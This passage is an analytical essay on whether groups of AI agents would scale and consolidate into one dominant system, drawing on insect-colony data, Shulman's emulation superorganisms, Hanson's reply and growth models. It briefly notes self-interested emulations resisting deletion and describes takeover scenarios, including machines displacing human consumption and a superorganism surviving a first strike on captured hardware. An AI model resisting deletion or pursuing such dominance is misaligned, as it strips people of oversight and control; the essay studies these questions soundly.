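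If paper wasps lose output because each female wants to be the one that breeds, agents with no interests of their own might avoid the loss. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) develops this idea for whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its owner's work. He calls a group of them a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The abstract of his talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010) compares such groups to the social insects.

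Shulman sees three main advantages:

- The group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold.
- It could try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies and keep the version that did best.
- It could test one saved version's loyalties thoroughly, and every copy would start out with the same loyalties. Deleting copies after a short time would keep them from drifting.

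A self-interested emulation would resist deletion, so a group of self-interested ones couldn't do most of this.

If AI agents share aims, their closest counterparts in nature are sterile workers, which can't found a nest and so have much less to gain from holding back. Honey bees and large-colony ants are therefore better comparisons than paper wasps. But in those bees and ants, output per worker stays roughly level as colonies grow. So the stronger the case that agents cooperate, the less the insect evidence supports the claim that gains from adding agents level off.

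In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. The 16 agents that wrote the C compiler illustrate his point, since they shared a goal but still undid each other's changes. Hanson also observes that species and human organisations tend to achieve much less loyalty on large scales than on small ones. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, the group loses what the copies learn on different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge what they learned. The best all-rounder may also be worse at each task than a specialist.

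He thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before it is created that its life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. He thinks emulations would, at most, form somewhat larger organisations than people do. I find his point about coordination convincing, but his point about contracts is harder to apply to today's agents, which own nothing and don't negotiate their terms.

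Developers also can't assume that their agents share aims. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that training makes an agent optimise something, but the developer can't be sure what. They describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than others, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from the rest. The mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. This is roughly like workers in a nest laying their own eggs, except that the model has no queen or nestmates to stop them.

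The surest way to get agents with the same aims is to run copies of one model, but copies also share their errors. Mixing models from several developers makes the errors less alike but requires the operator to trust that each developer got the aims right.

### The opposite argument from energy

An argument from insects for one huge AI system could rest on respirometry instead of nest counts. In many ant species, large colonies use less energy per gram than small ones, so perhaps large groups of agents would get more done per unit of computing power.

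Low energy use is a gain only if output holds up, and it did not seem to in the one small ant species for which researchers measured both. In harvester ants, some of the saving seems to come from workers that stand still, and an operator of AI agents can already get that saving by switching agents off. The results on AI teams also point the other way, since the small teams that Kim and colleagues tested needed more turns per agent as they grew.

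AI has a source of growing returns that ants lack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a developer pays a large sum up front and only a little for each query, so the average cost falls as more people use the system. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and one cent per query to run. The average cost is 11 cents at 10 billion queries and 2 cents at 100 billion. It can never fall below one cent, so this advantage also levels off. These savings favour a few developers with many customers, but they don't favour large groups of agents, since the same developer could serve each customer with a team of three agents.

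### Two exponents that measure different things

The published slope of about 0.99 for large colonies and the published β of between 0 and 0.25 for teams of agents measure different things. Both are exponents on group size, but the colony slope measures work done, while β measures how much independent evidence a team has, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents scale far worse than ants. Bertalanič and Fortuna make this distinction themselves. They separate throughput, where taking more samples improves accuracy, from redundancy, and their law covers only redundancy.

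An imaginary colony with 100 foragers could have both an average haul of 10 units of food per forager per day and a correlation of 0.2 between any two foragers' hauls.

- The colony collects 1,000 units a day, 100 times what one forager collects, so b = 1.
- Its effective team size is only 4.8, the same as for 100 agents with that correlation, and can never pass 5, so β = 0.

Adding foragers brings in proportionally more food, but after the first few it hardly makes the supply per forager any steadier.

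The same goes for agents. If 100 copies of a model each work on a different bug, they can fix 100 times as many bugs as one copy, however alike they are. Their likeness does affect which bugs go unfixed, because if one copy can't fix a type of bug, the others probably can't either. If the 100 copies instead vote on a single question, how much the extra votes help depends almost entirely on how alike the copies are.

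Voting among AI agents is more like a honey bee swarm choosing a nest site than a colony raising brood, because both the agents and the swarm pool evidence. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) compares several animal societies with AI systems and classes the honey bee colony as a hybrid, centralised in its reproduction but highly democratic in choosing a new nest site. Nearly all the work since Michener rests on brood counts, which don't show how well a swarm makes that choice. The AI measure comparable to the colony slope would be finished work per agent on a job big enough to keep every agent busy. Kim and colleagues didn't measure this, since they gave small and large teams the same total budget.

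### From returns to scale to one large system

Suppose the gains from adding agents did shrink. Would that make consolidation, the merging of many AI systems into a few or one, unlikely?

Large insect colonies can outlast small ones even where each worker produces less. If k equal groups merge, the merged group produces k^b times as much as one of them did, whereas the separate groups together produced k times as much. Merging therefore raises average output if it multiplies the chance of survival by more than k^(1−b). For ten groups, the chance of survival has to rise by 29% if b = 0.89 and more than triple if b = 0.5. If b = 1, any improvement is enough.

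Like survival, success in a direct contest can matter more than output per member. Such a contest depends on each group's total output, and with b = 0.89 a group ten times as large produces 7.8 times as much. Shulman adds that willingness to take losses also matters. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90% of its own members in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for self-interested individuals, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on the hardware it captured.

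Constant returns, which are what the insect data mostly show, favour neither one system nor many. One group of 1,000 does as much as ten groups of 100, so something other than size has to decide. That something could be small. Suppose each group uses all of its output to add members, so that

dN/dt = aN^b

where a is how productive the group is at a given size. For b below 1, the solution is

N^(1−b) = N₀^(1−b) + (1 − b)at

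Over time, the starting size N₀ matters less, and N becomes proportional to a^(1/(1−b)). A group that is 10% more productive than its rival therefore ends up 1.1^(1/(1−b)) times as large.

| b | Eventual size relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | About 14,000 |
| 1 | No limit |

With b = 1 and equal productivity, a group that starts ten times as large stays ten times as large. With b above 1, that ratio grows.

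The model is crude, since it leaves out rivals bidding for the same chips and customers, and the largest ratios would take enormous growth to appear. But the pooled interval for large-colony insects runs from 0.89 to 1.10. **Even if agents scaled exactly as insects do, the data would allow both a modest lead and complete dominance.**

Arguments for a single dominant AI tend to rest on this kind of compounding, not on larger groups producing more per member. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that, because software can spread at no cost to all available hardware, differences in intelligence between rival AIs would probably compound until one of them dominated. Shulman's argument is similar. He describes the gain from fresh copies as a one-time multiplier of output, which in the growth model means a higher *a*. He expects that in a fiercely competitive market, even a modest advantage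 would let one lineage outbid the others for computing power. He thinks superorganisms could then police agreements with each other through joint monitoring teams, and so combine into a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

Dwarkesh Patel emphasizes shared knowledge in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He expects AI firms with millions of copies that share everything any of them learns, so that each firm looks from outside like one intelligence. Such sharing would prevent any loss of information when one agent hands work to another. Today's agents are far from that level of sharing because they pass each other summaries.

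Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, give a more formal version. They start from Friedrich Hayek's point that a central planner can't gather what people on the spot know, and argue that AI increasingly can. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers decide who should own the assets they work with. Take the extra value that a manager's effort creates together with headquarters, using only the manager's own assets, as 1. Let λ be the value when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α the value when the manager works alone. The way the parties split the proceeds gives the manager an incentive that differs between the two arrangements:

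- If headquarters owns the assets, the part that differs is λ/6.
- If the managers own them, it is 1/6 + α/2.

Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentives are never weaker under central ownership, so it is the better arrangement whenever this condition holds. If a manager alone achieves a fifth as much (α = 0.2), joint direction has to be worth more than 1.6 times as much to meet the condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, though they also discuss conditions that favour decentralisation. The condition doesn't depend on the number of workers, so output per worker in insect colonies doesn't bear on it.

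On the other side, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue from evolution that powerful AI will be a society and not a single mind. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, as when language let knowledge accumulate across generations. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) similarly criticises AI research for concentrating on one maximally powerful model. But a new social unit can also be seen as one entity, as when biologists who think in terms of superorganisms treat a colony of many ants as a single organism. The history that Evans and colleagues cite therefore fits Shulman's prediction about as well as theirs. *Just aware enough* (2026) faces the same ambiguity when it asks whether to evaluate awareness in the single agent or in the whole system, and it too cites insect colonies.

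The size of a team is also different from the reach of whoever controls it, so returns to team size don't by themselves show whether control will consolidate. If output per agent fell steeply beyond 100 agents, an operator with 10,000 would run 100 teams of 100 and still control all of them. Some ant species do something similar by spreading one colony over several nests. Falling returns would then limit the size of each team, while the difficulty of supervising many teams would limit the operator. Nick Bostrom argues in *What is a Singleton?* that extra layers of bureaucracy would be a heavy burden for some singletons, and that whether the gains from coordination outweigh this burden depends on how the singleton is organised. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of different societies within it.
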